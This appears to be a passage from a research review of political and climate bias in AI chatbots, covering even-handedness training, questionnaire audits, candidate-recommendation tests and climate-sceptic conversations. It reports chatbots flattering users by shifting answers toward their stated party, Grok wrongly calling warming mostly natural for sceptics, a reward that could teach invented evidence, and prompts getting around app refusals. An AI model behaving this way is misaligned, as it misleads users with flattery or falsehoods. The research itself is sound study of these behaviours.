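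| Model | Equal rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained Qwen had the highest average of the two scores under all four judge models the team tried, but it was still far from perfectly symmetrical. Its score of 61.5% corresponds to an average of about 0.8 on the judge's scale, where 0 means no bias, 1 means slight bias and 2 means frequent bias.

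The second measure, which the team calls "Helpfulness Consistency", averages scores for individual answers and does not measure consistency. A model that gave full help to the left and none to the right would score 50%, the same as one that gave partial help to both. A separate set of paired requests published by Anthropic gives better evidence, because the judge compares how a model treats the two sides. On these requests, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

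Training for equal treatment also changed the model's stances. Phan and colleagues repeatedly made Qwen choose between two US policy proposals and placed its choices on an axis with simulated American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Qwen moved from −8.1 before training to −5.0 after it. The reward for balanced descriptions may have caused this, but the team does not report the effect of each half of the training separately. They also caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

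By the team's measure, the training did not reduce helpfulness. But that measure gives lower scores for heavy caveats and long discussions of opposing views, which some users would find helpful. Under Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, for example, Claude should end one-sided pieces by presenting opposing perspectives. In a test of Claude Opus 4.7, adding these instructions to the system prompt raised its score for equal rhetoric from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of that fall probably reflects a disagreement about what makes an answer helpful.

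Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy or general ability, so it is unknown whether the training reduced accuracy. To earn a high mark for helpfulness, an answer had to contain specific evidence such as dates, statistics or court cases, but the judge was not told to check whether the evidence was real. A fairly small model trained with this reward could learn to invent convincing figures.

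None of the 50 test pairs is about climate, but the instructions for writing the training prompts use climate policy as an example, with urgent government action as the left's position and market solutions as the right's. Equal help is a reasonable goal for that dispute, and it is what Epstein wanted from ChatGPT in 2022. For a question about what causes warming, however, the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning account could be false balance. As precautions, the team instructed Gemini not to make incorrect claims in its slanted answers and included false balance in the judge's list of 38 manipulative techniques. They write that the method maintains consensus positions, but they did not test this on climate science.

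The method also depends on the left-leaning and right-leaning answers being equally slanted. If Gemini's right-leaning answers were milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would be left of centre, and Qwen would learn to treat it as balanced. The team checked four models as possible writers. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice because the two answers in more than half of its pairs were barely distinguishable. The answers in nearly all of Gemini's pairs differed clearly, but one side could still have been further from neutral than the other.

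### Where commercial models got their lean

These experiments prove that a reward can set a political lean, but not that commercial chatbots got theirs this way. Rozado produced similar shifts by imitation alone, so we can't tell from a finished chatbot's lean which kind of training produced it. He also warns against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately give their models political preferences. He suggests that a lean could be an unintended result of instructions to annotators, or of cultural norms that a model extends to political questions.

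Pretraining could also be a source of the lean. Rozado gave the same political tests to five base models, and their scores were near the centre, hardly different from those of random answers. But about 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, so the tests could have missed a real lean. In that case, even politically neutral fine-tuning might bring out a lean from pretraining by teaching the model to answer coherently, as may have happened with OLMo.

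The size of the shifts that Gaebler and colleagues found may not carry over to commercial training either. They deliberately rewarded one side's arguments, and they told models to write candidate answers with contrasting politics because repeated sampling usually gave very similar ones. A company's raters may see less varied answers and so have less influence. But reinforcement learning can push a model well beyond a fixed set of candidate answers, so a small tilt in a commercial reward could have a larger effect.

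A developer could find out whether the political comparisons in its preference data are the main cause of its chatbot's lean. It would repeat preference tuning from the same starting model, once with the original data and once with those comparisons removed or reversed. If the lean stayed the same, the comparisons would not be its main cause. Outsiders could run the same experiment on OLMo, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

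## Political audits: questionnaires, writing tasks and real accounts

Outsiders can still test finished chatbots for a political lean by sending them political questions or writing tasks and scoring the replies. The results of these tests, which researchers call audits, seem to conflict. Many audits place nearly every chatbot on the left, one found that GPT and Grok favored opposite parties, and another found most models near the middle of Swedish politics. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked, which answers they allowed and what information the chatbot had about the person asking.

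### Questionnaires written for people

The first audits used questionnaires designed for human voters. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website that has offered much the same 62 propositions since 2001. One is "The freer the market, the freer the people." The test taker picks one of four levels of agreement, and the site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In 2023, Jochen Hartmann and colleagues used this test to place ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter. Their paper's title also describes ChatGPT's orientation as pro-environmental.

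The site keeps its scoring formula secret. To work it out, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers and recorded the scores. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting predatory multinationals, affects neither. Because so few propositions decide the economic score, each one affects it a lot. By their figures, random answers would typically score about two points from the centre on economics and a little over one point on social questions, so a single run of the test is noisy.

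In a much broader audit in the winter of 2023–24, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and told them to choose one of the allowed answers. On the Political Compass they averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, and the results were far too consistent for random answering. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre. A quiz that matches Americans with parties put them closer to the Democrats and Greens than to the Republicans and Libertarians. But the Nolan Test, one of two he included for their academic background, classed most of the same chatbots as centrist.

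### The objection to forced choice

*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a post on AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticises forced-choice tests. They asked ChatGPT open questions about 62 statements of the kind these tests use. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered five directly. GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version, declined on 33 and answered 24. When made to choose from a list, both answered about 80% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these forced choices have little practical importance because people don't normally use chatbots this way. They are more interested in whether a chatbot nudges users in ordinary conversation, which outsiders can't study well without data on real use.

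Their post responded to a paper that put all 62 statements into one prompt and also asked the model how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. Another critic, Colin Fraser, reversed the order of the two parties in that prompt, and the model's own answers then mostly matched those it gave for the average Republican. *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) also showed that models' answers to political questionnaires change with wording and framing.

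Rozado's method is open to some of this criticism. GPT-4 gave no usable answer about 33% of the time, mostly because it said it had no political preferences, and Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times. If a chatbot declined nine times and then took a left-wing position, only that position would count toward its score. The scores therefore describe only the positions chatbots take when they take one, and users might rarely see those opinions.

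However, Rozado also ran the tests without the closing instruction to pick an answer. The share of unusable answers rose from 11% to 20%, but the chatbots' scores barely changed, so the instruction did not create the lean. The questions still listed the allowed answers, though, so this was not open conversation.

Newer studies have found a left lean under more varied conditions. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order. Most of the models were still libertarian-left on average, though all of these choices could move the score, as could having a model write out its reasoning first. The smallest models scored near the centre, but their answers may have had little to do with the questions, since random picks also average out to zero.

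Another study, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, used open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. More than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democratic and Republican readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. These ratings do not establish bias, but they show that the lean in this period was not just a product of forced choice, even if forced choice made chatbots look more opinionated than they usually are.

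### When the asker has a party

A chatbot's score also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,540 questions from Pew polls, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and the Political Compass. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests.

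This makes it hard to attribute the lean to one badly designed questionnaire. The Political Compass might even understate the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 propositions where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing answer, so a model that tends to agree with everything should score slightly to the right.

They then repeated the Political Compass, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that most divide the parties, but began each question with a sentence about the asker. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced the first words with "As a progressive Democrat". For the poll questions, they checked whether a model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans:

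| Stated asker | Share of questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel scored GPT-5 on the Political Compass from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Its score went from −1.07 with no stated asker to 0.47 with a conservative asker, so an auditor could have reported the same model as left-wing or right-wing by changing one sentence in the prompt. If GPT-5 had a fixed ideology, its answers should have stayed roughly the same whoever was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that researchers should test a model with a range of users and report how its answers vary, because a single score describes its answers to only one kind of user.

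The models shifted about eight times as far toward the conservative asker as toward the progressive one. Measured by Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues also used, their answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' for the conservative and 0.010 closer to Democrats' for the progressive, on a scale from 0 to 1.

By a rough calculation, the chatbots adapted about equally to progressive and conservative askers, not eight times more to conservatives, once the room to move in each direction is taken into account. They already gave mostly Democratic answers, which left little room to move further left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive asker raised the share of Democratic answers from about 74% to 89%, nearly 60% of the way to 100%. The conservative asker lowered it to about 29%, roughly 60% of the way to zero.

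The opening sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. A model is less likely to treat a person's employer as an instruction, but they found the same lopsided pattern, though weaker, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation.

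### Does the default lean come from guessing who is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the default left lean is sycophancy. When they asked models to describe the likely asker of a poll question, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which option this person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models chose the one that Democrats favour, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative.

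These replies are weak evidence for the explanation, because a left-leaning model may expect anyone to want the answer it would give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel tested the explanation more directly by replacing the presumed academic with somebody else on the 30 most partisan questions. Answers moved away from the Democratic ones by 0.035 for an "ordinary American" and 0.032 for a retiree, and hardly moved for a student doing civics homework. On the same questions, answers shifted by 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, the retiree should have made a bigger difference.

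Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They see this as a sign of adaptation rather than ideology. But with only six models, a correlation this large could be due to chance, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

The study shows convincingly that a user's stated politics can reverse a chatbot's answers, but the default lean probably doesn't come only from the chatbot's guess about the auditor. Preference tuning could contribute to both the reversal and the lean, but Törnberg and Schimmel did not test any model before and after tuning.

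### Picking candidates in 479 races

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for. It used the models' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programmers use a model without the consumer app. Both models could search the web. In the prompt, Convovo named a race, asked for one candidate and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026).

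These percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, went through Convovo's public data. The main sample had 479 races, and Convovo asked about each one three times:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT therefore chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66%. The 92% in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is a share of Grok's two-party picks, not of races. The contrast is very large even with refusals included, and it persisted in districts that heavily favoured the other party. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 strongly Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 strongly Democratic ones.

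OpenAI told TechCrunch that ChatGPT "is designed to be objective by default", that the test used a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo had also found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. This is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT tells its users to vote for Democrats, but a weaker answer to the charge that the underlying model leans politically, because a refusal can hide a lean. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said that simple prompts later got around the apps' refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, did not respond in time for TechCrunch's report.

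Web search makes the source of a chatbot's political lean harder to identify. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT also searched more for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

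At TechCrunch's request, Parikh turned search off for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined the other five races. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights and that Grok's comes from its searches. The first conclusion is reasonable, although weights reflect pretraining as well as preference tuning. The second is less well supported, because a model could have a lean and still refuse to choose. 林 also points out that the full version of this test changed two things at once, by removing search and supplying the names. In that version, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

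Every request to Grok's API included about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. If those tokens contained a system prompt, it may also have affected which searches Grok made or how it used the results.

Other studies have produced quite different results for Grok. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports an assessment in which Americans perceived Grok's answers to contentious questions as the most left-wing among the major models released by late summer 2025. SpaceXAI may have changed the model since then, but the tests also differ, since rating an explanation of abortion policy is a different task from counting votes. Grok's choice of sources may also vary with the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when answering questions about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok used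 *The New York Times* heavily.

### Writing tasks in Swedish

People often ask chatbots to write something without asking for their opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models on writing tasks such as essays, speeches and social media posts before Sweden's parliamentary election. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three wordings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), which made 24,717 prompts in Swedish for each model and 148,302 in total.

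Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from 2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). These ratings are provisional because two people have not finished checking the 540 texts the team prepared for them.

With neutral prompts, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. At least half of Grok's texts argued only in favour on 50 proposals. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. This probably has more to do with the prompts than with politics. The study's example of a "neutral" prompt is a request for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour.

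Answers to two proposals on gender show how this can mislead. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Their answers favored a liberal proposal and a conservative one about equally, as would be expected if they mostly followed the wording. Grok scored −0.46 on the first and 1.92 on the second, a consistently conservative position. Its answers also favored stricter deportation rules and prison sentences for children more than the other models' answers did.

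The researchers next compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions on 97 of the proposals came from voting advice websites:

distance = average over the 97 proposals of |model's score − party's score|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A party scores 2 or −2 for a firm position and 1 or −1 for a milder one. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, with distances from 1.45 to 1.52, but the gaps between parties were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For Grok, the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates were nearly tied.

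Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up toward the middle of Swedish politics. This result is partly due to how distance is measured. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average firmness of that party's positions. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, even if that party was on the far left or far right.

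Comparing different models' distances from the same party largely avoids this problem. Grok's distance from the socialist Left Party was 1.92, against 1.71 to 1.78 for the other models. Its distance from the nationalist Sweden Democrats was 1.57, against 1.68 to 1.75. This evidence that Grok is further right than the others is stronger than the evidence from the party rankings for a claim about the middle.

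The result is compatible with findings of a left lean in the United States, where Röttger and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of writing tasks and found that all the models they tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context explains the difference, since Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare, and a stance that counts as left-wing in the United States may be ordinary there. The proposals in their study include 15 on climate, environment and energy, such as higher petrol taxes and faster nuclear construction, but the distances to each party are calculated from all the proposals together.

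### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

API tests leave out any earlier conversations between a user and a chatbot. ChatGPT can draw on these, so a user who once mentioned a job or a political cause may get a different answer than a new user would. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, describes how Princeton University researchers measured this effect in the last days before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

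A browser extension sent the same questions through each participant's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, local news and whom to vote for. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

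Because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, the team had to separate the effect of memory from chance:

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers with the same setting

For instance, if two answers with memory off typically differ by 0.5 points, and answers with memory on and off differ by 0.6, memory accounts for 0.1 points. The measured effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory would be closer to the user's side than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

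The judges found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to the voting questions, both with memory on. In one case, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on. More often, the slant came from what an answer emphasised. The team also found that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*).

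These shifts are tiny compared with the reversals that Törnberg and Schimmel produced by stating the asker's party. The two studies used different scales and models, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that traces of a person's politics in old conversations would matter less than a party stated in the prompt. The Princeton results are preliminary and cover only ChatGPT. The questions came from political scientists, so the conversations were not entirely natural even though the accounts were real. Turning memory off did not make users anonymous, because a model can often still access a person's name and approximate location. A small average shift can also hide large changes for a few people, as the Michigan case suggests.

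The rarity of endorsements gives some support to OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT. However, comparing ChatGPT with memory on and off measures only the effect of memory. It would not detect a default lean towards one party that was equally strong in both settings.

### What the designs can and cannot show

None of these audits compares a commercial chatbot before and after preference tuning, so they can't show how much of a lean came from that stage. They are better suited to the following uses:

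| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced questionnaires (Rozado) | Which way a model leans when it has to choose | How often users would see those opinions |
| One questionnaire in many versions (Debevc and colleagues) | How far wording, language and format change a score | Whether the questionnaire's centre is politically neutral |
| Readers' ratings (Stanford Graduate School of Business) | Whether open answers seem slanted to people in both parties | Whether a slanted-seeming answer is inaccurate |
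| Questionnaires with a stated asker (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Whether a model changes its answers for different people | How much it adapts to users who never mention their politics |
| Forced picks with web search (Convovo) | Which party's candidates a model chooses when a developer demands a name | What app users normally see, or whether training, search or hidden instructions caused the choice |
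| Writing tasks (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Which proposals a model supports in ordinary kinds of text, and how models differ | Which party a mostly balanced model favours, or how chat history affects it |
| Real accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project) | How much memory changes the answers that ChatGPT users get | Whether ChatGPT is neutral with memory off, or how other chatbots behave |

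## Audits of climate answers

Most political audits combine climate answers with others in a general score, so a chatbot that doubted human-caused warming but favoured a carbon tax could be scored as moderate. Other researchers have tested climate and environmental answers separately, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, most chatbots stated the science firmly to every user. In another, most gave greener answers than the German public. Other tests found that chatbots tended not to blame business, or that they would repeat conspiracy theories. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, with some tests asking about facts and others about feelings, prices or whom to trust.

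### Telling a sceptic about the science

The most tightly controlled test is by Timoneda, who ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in 2026, 1,800 of them about climate change. In the climate conversations, a scripted user chats for seven messages, then asks whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat. The user presses twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they want.

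The script has five versions, one for each type of user: a strong sceptic, who calls man-made climate change "basically a hoax"; a moderate sceptic; an undecided user; someone who moderately accepts the science; and someone who strongly accepts it and calls climate change a serious crisis. In a further condition, the user asks the question straight away and reveals nothing. Each system had 50 conversations of each kind.

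GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers from 0 to 10. An answer that calls warming a hoax scores 0, one that treats acceptance and scepticism as equally credible scores 5, and one that accepts the human cause but plays down the danger scores 6 or 7. An answer scores 10 if it says without hedging that climate change is mainly human-caused and a serious threat, and Timoneda registered this score in advance as the target. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it declined to take a view or listed both sides without adopting either, and left refusals out of the averages.

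| System | Score, user reveals nothing | Score, strong sceptic | Score, strong accepter | Refusals on climate | Refusals on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 16% | 100% |
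| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0% | 85% |

The scores for a user who reveals nothing come from first answers only, while the other scores average all three answers.

GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the sceptic and the accepter practically the same answer, even though they had detected the user's politics. When the user asked near the end to be placed on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), DeepSeek gave a number in only 69 of 250 climate conversations, but on average it put strong sceptics at 2.05 and strong accepters at 7.00. All six systems adapted to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza.

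The same systems behaved differently on abortion. GPT answered nearly every user, but its average score fell from 8.40 for strong liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. DeepSeek took a position in only about a quarter of its answers, and these ranged from 8.21 for liberals to 0.09 for strong conservatives. On climate, the two systems' scores moved by 0.02 and 0.03 points. Claude declined most of the abortion questions but none of the climate ones.

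Timoneda's explanation is that a developer risks little by having a chatbot answer firmly when strong evidence supports the answer, whereas almost any clear position on abortion can look partisan. The results fit this, but they don't show that developers decided topic by topic how firm the answers should be. The climate answer could also be hard to shift because most pretraining text gives the same cause for warming.

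### How Grok and Gemma treated sceptics

Grok scored 9.64 when the user revealed nothing and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Between 22% and 31% of its answers to the two sceptical users wrongly called the warming mostly natural and also described the threat as exaggerated.

The fall from 9.64 probably understates the change for sceptics who stopped at Grok's first reply. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved it toward the scientific consensus by an average of 0.85 points each time, so its first answers to sceptics were probably worse than the average of all three.

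Moderate scepticism may also have shifted Grok's answers more than outright denial did. Across the five users, Grok's score rose by an average of 0.56 for each step toward accepting the science. If each user supplied about as many scored answers, that slope and the scores for the users at the two extremes imply a gap of roughly 2.5 points between the moderate sceptic and the moderate accepter, compared with 1.57 between the extremes. Timoneda found a clearer case in a smaller test on vaccine safety, with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, where Grok averaged 5.21 with strong sceptics but 3.71 with moderate ones. Perhaps Grok goes along more readily with a claim that a threat is exaggerated than with a claim that it is a hoax.

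Grok also scored lower with the strong accepter (8.35) than with a user who revealed nothing. Sycophancy does not explain this result, because the accepter wanted to hear that climate change is a serious crisis and got a weaker statement of the case. Grok may have been countering what it treated as alarm. It similarly argued for restrictions in the abortion conversations when strongly liberal users described their views.

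When Gemma took a position, it kept to the science, but it did so in only 52% to 58% of its answers to the two sceptical users, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. If each refusal is scored as a 5, on the assumption that it leaves the reader thinking the question is open, Gemma's average for strong sceptics falls from 9.47 to about 7.5. That is not far above the 6.78 for Grok, which never refused.

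These refusals are the study's closest measure of false balance, but a refusal could be either a reply that set out both sides of the cause of warming or one that declined to offer an opinion. To find out how often Gemma presented the science as an open question, someone would have to read its refusals and separate the two kinds. An average score can also hide false balance, because a system that scored 10 half the time and 5 the other half would have the same average as one that always played down the danger slightly.

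Timoneda also compared Grok 3, from February 2026, with Grok 4.3, but only on abortion. When Grok 3 took a position, it gave strongly liberal users strongly liberal answers, which Grok 4.3 no longer did. Because the comparison left out climate, the study cannot show whether Grok's treatment of climate sceptics changed between the two releases. The study is also hard to compare with a 2025 episode reported by Scientific American, in which Grok presented agency findings alongside denialist claims, because the question in that episode was only about urgency.

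Several features of the scoring limit what can be concluded from a 10. GPT-5.5 and Claude scored their own answers as well as the other models', although Timoneda found that the main results held with either judge alone. The check against human scoring used answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model, so nobody compared the climate scores with human scores. The scale also stops at 10, so an answer that exaggerated the danger would get the same score as a careful one. The test can therefore detect a lean toward denial but not toward alarm.

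### Greener than the German public

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked models about their attitudes as well as their knowledge. Two of the researchers work at the German Environment Agency, which helps run a survey of environmental attitudes every two years. The team gave 31 models 17 statements from this survey, in German, and compared the replies with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024.

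Seven statements measure feeling, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. Ten measure what the survey calls cognition, meaning how people think about environmental questions, not which facts they know. Someone who accepts all of climate science could still reject the statements that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment and that only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy can solve environmental problems.

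Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the population average on both feeling and thinking, and only four scored below it on both. The differences were moderate. All the models scored between 6 and 10 on scales from 0 to 10, and 22 fell within one standard deviation of the German results. Kunkel and colleagues conclude that those 22 match the attitudes of 68% of Germans. That figure is right for one measure with a bell-shaped spread, but fewer people fall within that range on two measures at once. Even so, most of the models would not stand out as green in a group of Germans, though it is unusual for so many to be on the same side of the average.

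Part of the lean could come from a tendency to agree with statements. By a rough count, agreement is the green answer to 12 of the 17 statements. A model that fully agreed with everything, including the statement that people greatly exaggerate the consequences of climate change, would score about 7 out of 10 on both measures. This makes scores near 7 hard to interpret, but it can't explain scores of 8 or 9. People also tend to agree with survey statements, so the comparison is still valid.

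Both Grok models were among the six lowest-ranking, but most of the other models were greener than the public, so a low rank does not mean hostility to environmental protection. Kunkel and colleagues also compared the models with five types of German respondent, and every model was closer to the supportive or ambivalent types than to the two that oppose environmental policy. They found no systematic link between a model's attitudes and its size, release year or country of origin.

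### Carbon prices and personal advice

The models' answers about the cost of carbon emissions were more moderate. Kunkel and colleagues asked them how many euros emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost and, separately, how much it costs society. Most answers were between €50 and €200. Eleven models gave answers of up to about €100, roughly in line with the European Union's market for emission permits, where the average auction price in 2025 was €73.43. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2024 at €300.

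A price below €300 can reflect a different judgment about the future as well as error. The agency's estimate uses a time preference of 1%, which gives slightly less weight to harm for each year further in the future. A higher rate gives a lower estimate from the same climate projections. But most models also recommended charging less for a tonne than their own estimate of the damage it causes. These answers may account for effects on households and industry, as Kunkel and colleagues suggest, or repeat familiar prices from the models' training text.

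These numbers may be unreliable because models handle large quantities badly. In the questions about preserving ecosystems, a model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. The price answers were also only weakly related to the attitude scores, so a model could endorse a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and still propose a carbon price close to the current one.

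The team also estimated how much following the models' advice on heating, electricity, travel and food would cut a person's emissions. The greenest advice would cut about four to five tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and the least green under one tonne. Both Grok models were in the lowest third for savings. These savings are hypothetical, since advice to buy an electric car would not cut the emissions of someone who already cycles everywhere.

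### "You are a" and "I am a"

In a further test with three models, Kunkel and colleagues added a role before the statements. In one version, the prompt told the model "You are the CFO of a large corporation", and in another the user said "I am the CFO of a large corporation." The other five roles included a sustainability manager, an economically liberal politician and an employee of a group campaigning for environmental justice. The team measured how far each role moved the model from its ordinary answers:

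shift = √[(F − F₀)² + (T − T₀)²]

F and T are the feeling and thinking scores with the role, and F₀ and T₀ are the scores without it. If a role lowers feeling from 8 to 7 and thinking from 8 to 6, the shift is √5, or about 2.2 points. The average shifts across the six roles were:

| Model | "You are a …" | "I am a …" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

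The first wording tells the model to play a role, so a shift in its answers shows that it can follow the instruction. The second gives information about the user, and Kunkel and colleagues interpret a shift there as sycophancy. On that reading, Claude was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT the least. The measure does not include the direction of a shift, but the team also found that the campaigner's role made all three models' answers greener and the politician's role made them less green.

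The survey's wording complicates this interpretation because many of the statements are in the first person, such as "It worries me when I think about the environmental conditions we leave". If a user has just introduced herself as a CFO, a model may reasonably take "me" to mean her and estimate what she feels, which would be prediction rather than flattery. The team could have separated the two by asking for the model's own assessment of statements without "me" or "I".

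The ambiguity may also help explain why Claude's answers seem to vary here but were almost perfectly consistent in Timoneda's test. Timoneda's question has the same answer whoever asks it, while worry about future generations and willingness to accept a lower standard of living differ from person to person. The two teams also tested different Claude models.

### Solutions and blame

Having a model choose from a list shows whether it will endorse a solution, but not which solutions it would propose unprompted. In *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, van der Ven, Corry and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots describe environmental problems. According to Kunkel and colleagues, the study found that chatbots favored incremental and technical solutions and tended not to hold powerful economic actors responsible. For instance, the chatbots rarely blamed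 investors for environmental damage.

This does not necessarily contradict the high scores on the German survey, where agreeing that only a fundamental reorganisation would work counted as green. A model can agree with a radical statement when someone presents it and still suggest modest measures when it writes its own answer. Political audits show a similar gap between forced choices and open replies.

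Whether the preference for modest measures is a fault depends on one's politics. An environmental campaigner may see it as protecting companies that profit from fossil fuels. A supporter of markets may think better technology and gradual change are most likely to work. More of the question of blame can be answered with facts, since researchers can document how much a company emits and what it knew about the consequences. But they can't determine by measurement alone how to divide moral responsibility between producers, investors, governments and the people who buy the fuel.

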